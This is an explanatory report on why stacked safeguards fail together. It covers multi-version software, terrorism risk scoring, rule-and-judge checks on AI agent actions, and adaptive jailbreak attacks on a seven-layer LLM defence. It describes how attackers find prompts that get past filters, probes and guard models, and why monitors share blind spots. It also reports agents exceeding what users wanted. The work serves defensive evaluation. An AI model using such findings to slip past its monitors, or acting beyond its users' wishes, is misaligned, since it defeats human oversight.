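The formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs that teams might write. A particular pair can do better or worse, since a given program either fails on an input or doesn't. Littlewood makes this point about the 27 programs, where the behaviour of a three-version system depended on which three the engineer happened to pick. He also complains that people used "independent" loosely, as if independent development guaranteed independent failures. In the model, the teams work entirely separately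 and their failures on any one input are independent, but their failures become dependent when the input is uncertain.

Littlewood describes a very similar model that Hughes published in 1987 for identical hardware components. If an emergency cooling system has two pumps and one of them doesn't start, the conditions are probably stressful for pumps in general, so the other is more likely to fail too. Engineers often allow for this with a *beta factor*, the chance that when one component fails, the others fail from the same cause. Littlewood cites an example in which two of three components must work and the system may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. If failures were independent, each component could fail 18 times in 1,000 demands, but realistic beta factors reduce this to five.

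A fixed beta factor may also be too optimistic. Littlewood points out that work to improve each component's reliability might remove mostly its individual faults and leave the shared ones in place. Knight and Leveson similarly suggest, in discussing their own results, that ordinary debugging and testing may catch the unusual mistakes and miss the common ones.

### Building versions by different methods

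Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the teams draw on the same population of possible programs. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller dropped this assumption. An engineer might require one team to use a different programming language or a different way of testing, so that each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB. The chance that a program from each method fails on the same random input is then:

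joint failure rate = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be difficult for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would.

In the earlier example, suppose that method B also fails half the time on 10% of inputs, but not necessarily the same 10%. If the two groups of difficult inputs don't overlap, the joint failure rate is zero. If 1% of all inputs are difficult for both methods, the joint rate is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.25%, which equals the product of the two methods' failure rates. With more overlap, the joint rate is higher than the product, up to 2.5% if the groups are identical.

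Littlewood thinks a negative covariance is unlikely in practice, but he still argues that two programs written by different methods are a better choice than two written by the same method, other things being equal. The joint failure rate for a mixed pair can't exceed the geometric mean of the rates for two method A programs and two method B programs, so a mixed pair is never worse than two programs written by the worse method. But if method B is much worse than method A, two A programs may still be the better pair.

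### Programs written by AI models

AI models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and two studies from 2026 examined whether those versions fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the launch interceptor experiment with coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code. They combined five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages into 69 configurations. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on the million random inputs.

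More than half of the 48 programs never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs, where independence predicts 115. The mismatch was far larger among the 13 Pascal programs, where two or more failed together on 419 inputs and independence predicts about three. The overall ratio is smaller mainly because one program failed on 10,469 inputs, and its expected overlaps by chance with the other programs account for about 85 of the 115 predicted joint failures.

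Using a different language or agent did not reliably stop programs from failing on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues could calculate phi for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and in 81 of them the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The usual cause was that programs checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by calculating the circle through all three, although a smaller circle often contains them. A few other programs failed because of how they rounded angles, much as some of the students' programs had in the 1980s.

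Majority voting still reduced the failures. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a group of three failed on 131, averaged over all 17,296 possible groups. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But the one bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and the other 47 averaged only about 173. Much of the improvement therefore comes from outvoting a program that better testing might have removed. If the programs had failed independently, a typical group of three would have failed on fewer than one input per million.

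Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with twelve models, 224 programming problems, five languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and compared which of the remaining tests each pair of programs failed. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the share was 72%.

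They then let groups of programs vote. The average program solved 88% of problems completely, a group of three 90% and a group of five 91%. Groups of three achieved 43% of the gain that independent failures would have given, and groups of five 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, these shares fell to 27% and 24%. Mixing languages helped a little, and varying the prompt, for instance by asking for an unconventional solution, helped even less. The two models whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. This fits Littlewood and Miller's account, in which programs have to come from methods for which different inputs are difficult.

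Nogueira and colleagues calculated the chance overlap as if every test were equally hard, which they acknowledge is not the case. The excess they found over chance therefore reflects both differences in difficulty and any habits the models share. That combined excess is what matters for multiplying failure rates, but it doesn't show that the models resemble each other more than human programmers do. The percentages also depend on which problems they chose, because they left out those that most programs solved or failed badly. They didn't test the largest models, partly because of the cost.

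In both studies, as in 1986, voting among different versions reduced failures on average by less than multiplying their failure rates would predict, even though nobody was trying to make the programs fail. Whether the reduction justifies the expense depends on the alternatives. The best pair of models that Nogueira and colleagues tested solved 97% of problems, while the best single model solved 98%.

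In the example with 10% difficult inputs, two programs fail together on 2.5% of random inputs. An attacker who learns which inputs are difficult and sends only those will make both programs fail together 25% of the time, a hundred times the product of their failure rates on random inputs. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini later applied this kind of model to security, where attackers look for the difficult inputs.

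## Terrorism risk scores and an opponent who responds to them

Counterterrorism planners have also argued about whether to multiply probabilities when an opponent can respond. Their method, *probabilistic risk assessment*, came from studying accidents in engineered systems such as nuclear reactors. An analyst breaks an accident into a sequence of events, estimates the probability of each event given the ones before it, and multiplies the estimates.

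The US Department of Homeland Security adopted a formula of this kind to divide counterterrorism grants among states and cities. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Homeland Security's Risk Assessment Methodology* (2007) traces how it developed. At first officials simply measured risk by population. For 2004 and 2005 they added up scores for threat, critical infrastructure and population density, and from 2006 they multiplied:

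risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. If a port has a 1% chance of being attacked in a given year, an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people, the risk is five expected deaths a year.

In practice, by 2007 the department had in effect set vulnerability to 1 everywhere because it had trouble telling areas apart. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), most grant programmes weighted threat at 20% and consequence at 80%, and consequence depended mainly on population. As a result, the formula was again roughly a measure of population.

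### Floods and attackers

The Research Council, which advises the US government on science, accepted the formula for natural hazards. Records of a river's flow give the probability of a flood, engineers can estimate whether a levee will hold, and surveys of buildings show what a flood would destroy. The river does not choose a different town to flood because one levee has been strengthened.

Terrorists may look for targets where success is likely and the loss would be large, so the three factors depend on each other and change when the defender acts. The National Research Council points out that an analysis which ignores this can overstate the value of a defence if attackers switch to another target, and understate it if they give up. Norman Rasmussen, who led the best-known early risk study of nuclear reactors, warned in 1976 that the study treated failures as basically random, and wrote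 that for deliberate action "such an assumption is surely not valid".

Multiplying the probability of an attack by the probability of success given an attack always gives the probability of a successful attack, whether or not the two are related. The Research Council accepts that analysts could in principle multiply estimates that allow for the dependence between the factors. But the product can't easily represent feedback, where a decision that lowers vulnerability in one place raises the threat in another.

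An earlier committee of the National Research Council made a similar criticism in 2008, when it reviewed the department's assessment of 28 biological agents that terrorists might release. Experts had estimated the probability of each choice the terrorists would make, and the model treated those choices like chance events in a natural disaster. The committee wanted the analysts to derive the probabilities from what the attackers want and what they can see of the defences. It advised the department not to use the assessment until it had corrected this and other faults, including mathematical errors.

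### The case for estimating anyway

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the method against the 2008 committee in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They treat a probability as a measure of someone's degree of belief. On this view, an analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 10% is describing what the evidence supports, which is possible even though the attacker makes their own choices.

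Officials also have to decide where to spend the money, and if they don't have numbers they will rely on words. In 1951 US intelligence called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate, had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the State Department had understood the odds to be considerably lower. When Kent asked his co-authors what odds they had in mind, the answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20. This is good evidence that people can find disagreements by giving numbers that they would miss by using words, but it doesn't show that any of the numbers was right.

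Ezell and colleagues accept that terrorists adapt, and propose estimating probabilities for the present defences and reassessing them whenever the defences change. Because it is hard to know whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, they would often show officials the old and new estimates side by side. They doubt that the alternatives are free of problems, and describe the committee's proposal as assuming that an attacker always makes the choice that best serves their objectives. They go further and claim there is "no fundamental difference" between conditioning probabilities on current knowledge for terrorism and doing so for natural or engineered systems.

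### A ranking that the attacker reads

Brown and Cox (2011) try to refute that claim with small examples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. In one, the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker knows the ranking and avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard to carry out. The attacker therefore chooses the third, so the two attacks ranked most likely have zero probability, whatever order the experts choose.

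In another example, an attacker who doesn't know which attack would work tries the one that the defender rates most likely to succeed. Any ranking would then correctly predict which attack is tried, even one the experts drew up at random. The experts might produce the same ranking in both examples, even though the defender should expect different attacks.

Even without a ranking to read, an attacker can raise the probability of success by waiting for better conditions. Suppose an attack's chance of success varies daily and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An attack on a random day succeeds half the time. An attacker who strikes only when the chance is at least 0.9 waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. Estimating the "probability of success given an attack" therefore requires knowing how patient the attacker is.

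### Two targets

Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem either. Brown and Cox show this with an example in which the attacker can carry out plan A or plan B, but not both. At first, both sides believe that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an undefended target kills one million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting them to 200,000 at either target.

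The ordinary analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should protect B heavily. Expected deaths are then 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000, compared with 120,000 if the defender splits the protection.

Now suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, but can learn nothing more about A. With probability 0.6 the research shows that B will succeed, and the attacker goes ahead. With probability 0.4 it shows that B will fail, and the attacker tries A instead, which still succeeds with probability 0.3. Protecting only B saves 900,000 lives in the first case and none in the second:

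0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

Splitting the protection saves 800,000 lives whenever either plan succeeds:

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 480,000 + 96,000 = 576,000

Splitting is now better by 36,000 lives. The ordinary analysis was right about B, where the chance of a successful attack is 0.6 with or without the research, but it wrongly gave A a probability of zero. The research spares the attacker a wasted attempt on B, which adds a 0.12 chance of a successful attack on A.

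The ordinary analysis gives the right answer if the research can't change the attacker's choice. In Brown and Cox's example of this, research moves the estimate for B to either 0.8 or 0.4, and the estimate for A to either 0.35 or 0.25. B's lowest possible estimate is still higher than A's highest, so the attacker always chooses B and the defender should protect B heavily.

### What the defender doesn't know

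In a letter to the journal, Ezell objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox quote the letter and answer it in Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. They reply that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and point to an invented set of past attacks from their first article:

| Attackers | Successes with plan A | Successes with plan B |
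|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

B is easier than A for both kinds of attacker. It looks harder in the first row only because elite attackers have mostly used A. The defender sees only that row, and so concludes that A is the weak point. If the defender strengthens A and all attackers move to B, the overall success rate on these figures rises from 29% to about 49%, rather than falling to 11%.

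Ezell also complained that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work for real terrorism. Brown and Cox answer that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Their examples do refute the claim that the formula reliably shows where to put defences, but they can't show how often it fails in practice or that another method would do better. Brown and Cox's evidence that experts predict adversaries slightly worse than chance comes from research on political forecasting, which differs from assessing classified reports about a particular plot.

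Brown and Cox make a stronger criticism of a crisis-forecasting system. Ezell had cited its standards of 80% accuracy and 70% precision, but they quote an evaluation that found a naive model could come close to these figures mainly by predicting that whatever had been happening would continue. Such a model misses every new conflict, which is the event a defender most needs to predict.

### Planning against a set of probabilities

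When a defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend listing the attack probabilities consistent with what is known, which they call an *uncertainty set*, rather than looking for one correct probability. The defender then chooses the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss over that set, which is a form of robust optimization.

For the two plans, they give three pairs of probabilities. The attacker always chooses B if research can't change the choice. If only B can be researched, the probabilities are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. If the attacker can find out whether each plan will work, and prefers A when both will, they are 0.3 and 0.42, and with probability 0.28 there is no attack because neither plan would work. Their assumptions give these expected deaths:

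| What the attacker can find out | Protect A heavily | Protect B heavily | Protect both lightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes the choice | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |
| Worst of the three | 612,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Protecting both lightly has the smallest worst case, but it leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than protecting B if the attacker has no useful research to do. A defender who ruled out the third row and could assign probabilities to the first two would protect both lightly only if the chance that the attacker can research B were above 62.5%. The robust method does not need that estimate, but it may be too cautious when one is available.

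Brown and Cox also say that the risk in this example is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because an attack is then no longer certain. The probability of an attack is lowest in that case, but expected deaths are not. Without any defence, expected deaths rise from 600,000 with no useful research to 720,000 with research into both plans, because a fully informed attacker launches only attacks that succeed.

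*Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, Brown, Carlyle and Wood's appendix to the 2008 review, goes further by letting the attacker choose any attack on the list after seeing the defences. In its example, each of three attacks would do ten units of damage if the defender did nothing. With three units of money to spend, the best defence cuts the damage to six, eight and seven units. It also pays for an emergency response, which the defender divides so that the last two attacks each do 6.5 units and the attacker gains nothing by switching between them.

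Their work partly answers Ezell's doubt about toy examples, because it draws on more than 100 studies of real infrastructure and includes a system that analyses electricity grids on a laptop. Even so, the Research Council's 2010 review says that fully game-theoretic methods were not yet ready for problems of realistic complexity. It recommended that the department explore them, along with models that update the probability of an attack as new evidence arrives. All of these methods also depend on the defender's list of possible attacks, so if the attacker thinks of a plan C, protecting A and B lightly may achieve nothing.

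### From attack plans to safeguard layers

A developer who multiplies miss rates may also get the attacker's probability of success wrong. The 0.1% for the three independent filters applies to a wording drawn at random, not to one the attacker has already found to work. Brown and Cox's condition, that research can't change the attacker's choice, would hold here only if every wording were equally likely to get through.

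The parallel is weak in other ways. Threat, vulnerability and consequence are not layers, since none of them can stop what another lets through, and they have no joint miss rate. Brown and Cox's attacker gets one attempt and learns by studying the targets beforehand, while someone attacking a chatbot can often fail hundreds of times and learn from each refusal. Developers also have far better data than terrorism analysts, who have few past attacks to study and can stage new ones only as exercises or simulations. Developers can run thousands of harmful prompts through a stack, or pay skilled people to attack it and count how often they succeed.

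## Checks on AI agents' actions, measured without an attacker

In October 2026 Yang published a test that ran labelled actions through a stack of checks on AI agents, without an attacker. An agent that writes code or manages servers proposes one action at a time, such as deleting a folder or sending a file to a web address, and the checks can stop each one before the computer carries it out.

The stack combined one layer of 174 text-pattern rules with four language-model judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. The judges rate the risks of an action, and every layer can answer "allow", "warn", "block" or "review".

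The 1,119 actions come from three collections. The rules' developers wrote the first 300 as a benchmark and tuned the rules on them. They later wrote another 630 and added a rule whenever one of these exposed a gap, so *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), the report that introduced the rules, does not present those 630 as a fresh test. The last 189 mostly concern cloud accounts, databases and software packages, which the rules did not target. A language model helped to construct them, and Yang kept only those for which an independent person, labelling blind, agreed with the original label. The stack should block 560 of the 1,119 actions, with 129 in the first collection, 344 in the second and 87 in the third.

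Each action also had a description written by a person, which Yang hid from the judges because it often revealed the answer. When a fifth judge, from the company DeepSeek, saw the descriptions in the third collection, its misses there fell from five to zero.

### Rules and judges miss different actions

The rules missed 75 of the 560 actions (13.4%) and Opus missed 59 (10.5%). Multiplying the two rates predicts that 1.4% of the actions, or about eight, would get past both checks. Seven actions (1.3%) did.

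Haiku also missed 59 actions. If Haiku and Opus failed independently, they would both miss about six actions (1.1%), but they both missed 29 (5.2%). When Opus missed an action, Haiku missed it about half the time, while the rules missed it 12% of the time, close to their usual rate.

*AgentTrust*, a second paper by Yang (2026), offers an explanation. Some actions are dangerous because of their wording, and a text pattern can catch them, as with a command to erase the whole disk. Others look the same as harmless actions. A command that sends data to an outside address might report usage statistics or steal a customer list, and a pattern that blocks one will block the other. A judge can take the destination and the content into account. When Yang wrote extra rules for cloud services, accuracy on the third collection rose from 48% to 56%, but it did not change for databases, monitoring or the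 software supply chain, where the verdict tends to depend on intent.

### The number of equivalent layers

To compare stacks, Yang asks how many independent layers would give the observed joint miss rate. Let g be the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. If every layer missed a share g of actions, n independent layers would together miss g^n. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate and solving for n gives:

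n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, and n is −4.38 / −2.13, or about 2.06. This is above 2, so the two layers miss together slightly less often than independent layers would. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105, and n is −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.32. On a logarithmic scale, the second judge adds about a third of what an independent layer with the same miss rate would add.

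The lowest possible score is usually above 1. Two layers can't jointly miss more actions than the better one misses alone, so n is at least ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g). This floor equals 1 only if the miss rates are equal. If one layer misses 5% of actions and another misses 50%, including everything the first one misses, the second layer adds nothing, yet the pair scores 1.62. Yang therefore reports the floor beside every score, along with how far the score is from the floor towards the full number of layers.

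| Pair | Product of miss rates | Both miss | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 | 1.06 |
| Rules and Haiku | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.94 | 1.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.13 | 1.06 |
| Haiku and Opus | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 1.8% | 7.7% | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 1.8% | 8.8% | 1.21 | 1.12 |

More judges help only slowly. The three Claude models together score 1.47, less than two independent layers.

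Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Nine models from seven families labelled how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Kohli used Kish's effective sample size, k / (1 + (k − 1)·phi), where k is the number of judges and phi is the average correlation between their errors. With a phi of 0.39, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise this above about 2.6.

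Kish's formula applies to a panel that votes, and for a given number of judges its result depends only on their correlation. Two judges with a phi of 0.4 count as 1.43 votes whatever their error rate. Under a veto rule, the same two judges count as 1.45 equivalent layers if each misses 30% of actions, but only 1.20 if each misses 1%. Multiplication would count them as two layers in both cases, so it overstates the number of equivalent layers more when the judges miss fewer actions.

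### How firm the result for the rules is

Because there were only seven joint misses, the 95% interval around the score for the rules and Opus is wide. It runs from 1.72 to 2.48, which corresponds to a joint miss rate between about 0.5% and 2.6%. Yang also tested whether the rules and each judge were close to independent, using the odds ratio, which compares the odds that a judge misses an action the rules missed with the odds that it misses one they caught. Independence gives a ratio of 1, and Yang decided in advance to count a pair as close enough if its ratio was shown to lie between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs met this standard after correction for multiple tests. The study therefore detected no association between the rules' misses and the judges', but it did not show that they are independent.

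The pooled figure also depends on the mix of collections. The rules made 46 of their 75 misses in the third collection, and each judge also missed at most three of those 46. In the second collection, the rules and Opus missed six of the same actions, about twice as many as multiplying their miss rates in that collection predicts. The three or so extra shared misses could easily be chance, but a developer whose agents mostly do the kind of work in the second collection shouldn't count on the pooled 1.3%.

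Yang then repeated the measurement with fixed model versions. Individual miss rates differed greatly between versions. Sonnet 5, the version used for the main results, missed 95 of the 560 actions and raised false alarms on four of the 379 harmless ones, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and raised 76 false alarms. The two kinds of pair still differed. With "review" counted as a miss, pairing the rules with a judge gave scores between 1.88 and 2.18, while pairing two judges gave scores between 1.20 and 1.37.

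It held less well on RedCode-Exec, another team's collection of risky shell code snippets. Of the 558 snippets that every judge assessed, the rules missed 431 and the judges missed between 336 and 407. Pairing the rules with a judge got a little under halfway from the floor to 2, while pairing two judges got 11–19% of the way. Multiplying the miss rates would have been clearly too optimistic for both kinds of pair.

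### What a layer adds to the others

Developers usually report how accurate a check is on its own. To see whether this predicts how much the check adds to a stack, Yang took each possible trio of judges, found the actions that all three missed, and counted how many an extra layer would catch. Across the four trios, the rules caught a total of 86 and a fourth judge caught 22, again with "review" counted as a miss. On their own, the rules missed 13.9% of actions under this definition and the judges missed 13.3% on average, so solo accuracy did not predict the roughly fourfold difference.

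Improving a layer can also fail to improve the stack. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rules' solo miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the number of joint misses stayed at 86. All four judges already stopped every action that the extra rules newly caught in the third collection. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of actions on its own, yet it caught nine that a trio of judges had missed. A layer's contribution depends on how it performs on the actions that get past the others, and its solo miss rate averages that small group with everything else.

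The extra rules also show a weakness in the equivalent-layers score. In the third collection, with "review" counted as caught, they lowered the score for the rules and Opus from 1.75 to 1.61, although the pair together missed the same number of actions as before. The score fell because the rules' own miss rate had fallen while the joint miss rate had not changed. A high score also doesn't mean that a stack is safe. Two independent layers that each miss half of all actions score 2 and let through 25%, whereas Haiku and Opus score 1.32 and let through 5.2%.

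Yang warns against concluding that extra rules are always redundant, since the result rests on one set of rules and fewer than 20 newly caught actions. The result is still enough to show that a check's accuracy on its own can be misleading.

### When a check sends the action to a human

GPT-5.5 gave a "review" verdict on 47 of the 560 actions, far more often than any other layer, so its results depend most on whether "review" counts as a catch. It missed 1.4% of actions if those verdicts count as catches, by far the lowest rate of any judge, and 9.8% if they count as misses, about the same as Opus.

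Whether "review" counts as caught changed five of Yang's conclusions, and counting it as caught made GPT-5.5 look better each time. Its errors then seemed only weakly correlated with those of the other judges, with a phi between 0.15 and 0.25, but under the stricter count every pair of judges had a phi of at least 0.33. As a fourth judge, GPT-5.5 appeared to catch 21 actions that all three Claude models had missed, but eight of those were "review" verdicts. The main contrast hardly changed, because Opus and the rules rarely return "review". Under the stricter count, the rules and Opus still missed seven actions together, and Haiku and Opus missed 35 together instead of 29.

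Yang had no human reviewers, so the study can't show which count is right. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some evidence that counting every referral as a catch is generous. The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks in which an agent asked them to approve its commands, and in each session one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and testers rejected only six of the ones it missed.

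Together, the testers and the automated check would have missed 110 commands (10.4%), compared with 11.0% for the check alone. The pair's score of 1.92 equivalent layers is only 0.04 above its floor of 1.88, though it looks almost perfect on its own.

Anthropic's study of its own product tested people who had to approve a stream of mostly harmless requests. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Reviewers who see only the few actions that a judge has flagged might pay much closer attention. It makes sense for developers to test their reviewers on planted dangerous actions, as Anthropic did, and give review only as much weight as the results justify.

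### Why the judges miss the same actions

Judges could miss the same actions because those actions are difficult for any judge, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software, or because the judges share a weakness, such as a disguise that fools all of them. Adding a different kind of judge as the next layer might make up for a shared weakness, but that judge would still struggle with an action that is ambiguous in itself.

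Yang scored each action's difficulty by the share of other layers that missed it, leaving out the two judges under comparison, and then compared actions of similar difficulty. When only the other two judges were used to score difficulty, it accounted for 54% or 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how "review" counts. Adding the rules to the score lowered these figures to 32% and 48%, because the rules' misses are a poor guide to what judges find hard. The data don't show which score is right, so Yang concludes that difficulty's share can't be determined. Scoring difficulty by judges' misses also means that a weakness all the judges share will look like difficulty.

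Yang tested whether judges share a weakness for disguised commands and found no evidence of one. The test marked 65 actions whose text concealed the command, for instance by encoding it. Among actions of similar difficulty, pairs of judges missed the concealed ones together less often than the others, while a shared weakness would produce the opposite. But each pair missed at most three concealed actions together, so the test can't rule out a modest effect.

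Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 human labellers disagreed, which avoids using one model to grade another. On the main dataset, the nine judges' majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Human disagreement explained only 7% of that gap, and no more than about a third on any dataset, even with finer groups of items. Labelling sentences is a different task from judging an agent's actions, but the result suggests that many of the items models get wrong together are not especially hard for people.

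Using judges from different companies helped little. Pairing the DeepSeek judge with each of the others gave scores between 1.26 and 1.34 under the stricter count, barely above the 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly estimates that ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and finds that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed does not remove their shared errors.

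### Miss rates on unfamiliar actions

The rules had a miss rate of 52.9% in the third collection, so they would let through about half of what the other layer misses even if the two layers failed independently. In the second collection, a stack of rules and one judge missed fewer actions than a stack of two judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons under the stricter count, and every difference was statistically significant. As a result of the rules' high miss rate in the third collection, the stack with rules did better in only one of the 12 comparisons there. Yang had planned to report its advantage as a main finding but withdrew it.

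The miss rate of a language-model check also depends on the cases used to test it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports two miss rates for the same automated check, 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The second rate rests on about nine misses, but it comes from behaviour the check meets in practice. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

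None of these changes involved an attacker. Yang tested the layers on fixed actions, unlike Alotaibi and Ahmed, who measured a stack under attack. An attacker who words an action to avoid the rules could use the same text to mislead the judge. Because the scores describe only these collections, Yang warns developers who face an adaptive attacker that a score near 2 does not mean they are protected against an attack aimed at the joint miss set, the actions that every layer lets through.

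## A seven-layer jailbreak defence attacked layer by layer and as a whole

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse. In *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) put seven safeguard layers around a model and attacked them with a program that kept changing its prompts in response to the layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the experiment with more controls, and some of the conclusions changed. Unlike Yang's test, this experiment could compare what each layer misses on its own with what an adaptive attacker gets past all seven.

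The stack protected two open models from 2023, each with about seven billion parameters: Vicuna-7B-v1.5, which is easy to jailbreak, and Llama-2-7b-chat, which is much harder. The attacker tried to get each model to produce 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and optimised a separate prompt for each behaviour against the defence in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every search three times with different random choices, so each success rate is based on 300 attempts. An attempt counted as a success if another language model judged the answer harmful.

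Two layers are filters that check only the surface of the text. The likelihood filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the anomaly filter blocks unusual sequences of characters. Two probes, which are small classifiers, check the protected model's internal activations for signs of harm, one early in the network and one halfway through. A separate guard model with eight billion parameters classifies both the request and the answer. A priming prompt nudges the protected model towards refusing, and an aggregator has the model answer several altered copies of the prompt and returns an answer from the majority. These last two layers don't block anything themselves. The filters and probes had thresholds meant to block 1% of ordinary instructions.

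### What "failing together" can mean

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- *Behaviour overlap*: the attacker attacks each layer separately, and the tester counts the behaviours on which both attacks succeed, even if they used different prompts.
- *Prompt overlap*: both layers receive the same prompts, and the tester counts those that get past both. This is the joint miss rate in the two-layer formula.
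- *Stack success rate*: the attacker attacks the assembled stack, and the tester counts the harmful answers.

Suppose that for one behaviour the attacker finds prompt A, which gets past the likelihood filter, and prompt B, which gets past the guard model. The behaviour counts towards the behaviour overlap, but if the guard model blocks A and the likelihood filter blocks B, neither prompt counts towards the prompt overlap. Neither overlap shows whether some prompt C gets past both layers, and someone attacking the stack will look for such a prompt. In the earlier example of three filters that miss separate groups of wordings, an attacker can get past any one filter, but no wording gets past all three.

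The stack can also do worse than the behaviour overlap suggests, because searches depend partly on luck. Suppose two layers do nothing and a search succeeds 80% of the time on a given behaviour. Separate searches against each layer both succeed only 64% of the time, while a single search against the two layers together still succeeds 80% of the time.

### Miss rates that change with the attack

The five layers that can block were tested on Vicuna with 100 attack prompts that read like ordinary text, 100 attack prompts containing a garbled string, and 100 undisguised harmful requests.

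| Layer | Fluent attack prompts blocked | Garbled attack prompts blocked | Plain requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Anomaly filter | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Early probe | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Middle probe | 0% | 22% | 89% |
| Guard model | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The likelihood filter has a miss rate of 0% or 100%, depending on which attack the tester chose. A miss rate depends on both the layer and the attacker, so neither figure describes the filter alone. Using the 0% from the garbled prompts when multiplying miss rates would make any stack containing the filter look perfect.

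The middle probe's 89% on plain requests is misleading in a more ordinary way. It is a good result on the kind of test set easiest to collect, but an attacker who adapts the prompts reduces it to zero. Defences with stronger published results have failed in the same way. In 2025, attackers who adapted to each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

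Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar problem with the guard model when they added a second automated search that worked differently. The longer search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per behaviour and the shorter one tried 24. The table gives the share of attempts on Vicuna that produced a harmful answer.

| Defence | Longer search | Shorter search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
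| Early probe | 75% | 21% |
| Anomaly filter | 74% | 24% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The shorter search succeeded six times as often as the longer search against the guard model, but did much worse against every other defence, as its small budget would suggest. Anyone who had run only the longer search would have concluded that the guard model stops nearly everything.

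The shorter search failed on 81% of its attempts against the guard model, which Alotaibi and Ahmed cite in the guard model's favour. But it also failed on 78% of its attempts against the undefended model, so the guard model seems to have added very little against this attack. The comparison is rough because the searches against a layer started from prompts already optimised against the undefended model, which gave them an advantage. An attacker who ran both searches against the guard model would have succeeded on 64 of the 300 attempts, or 21%.

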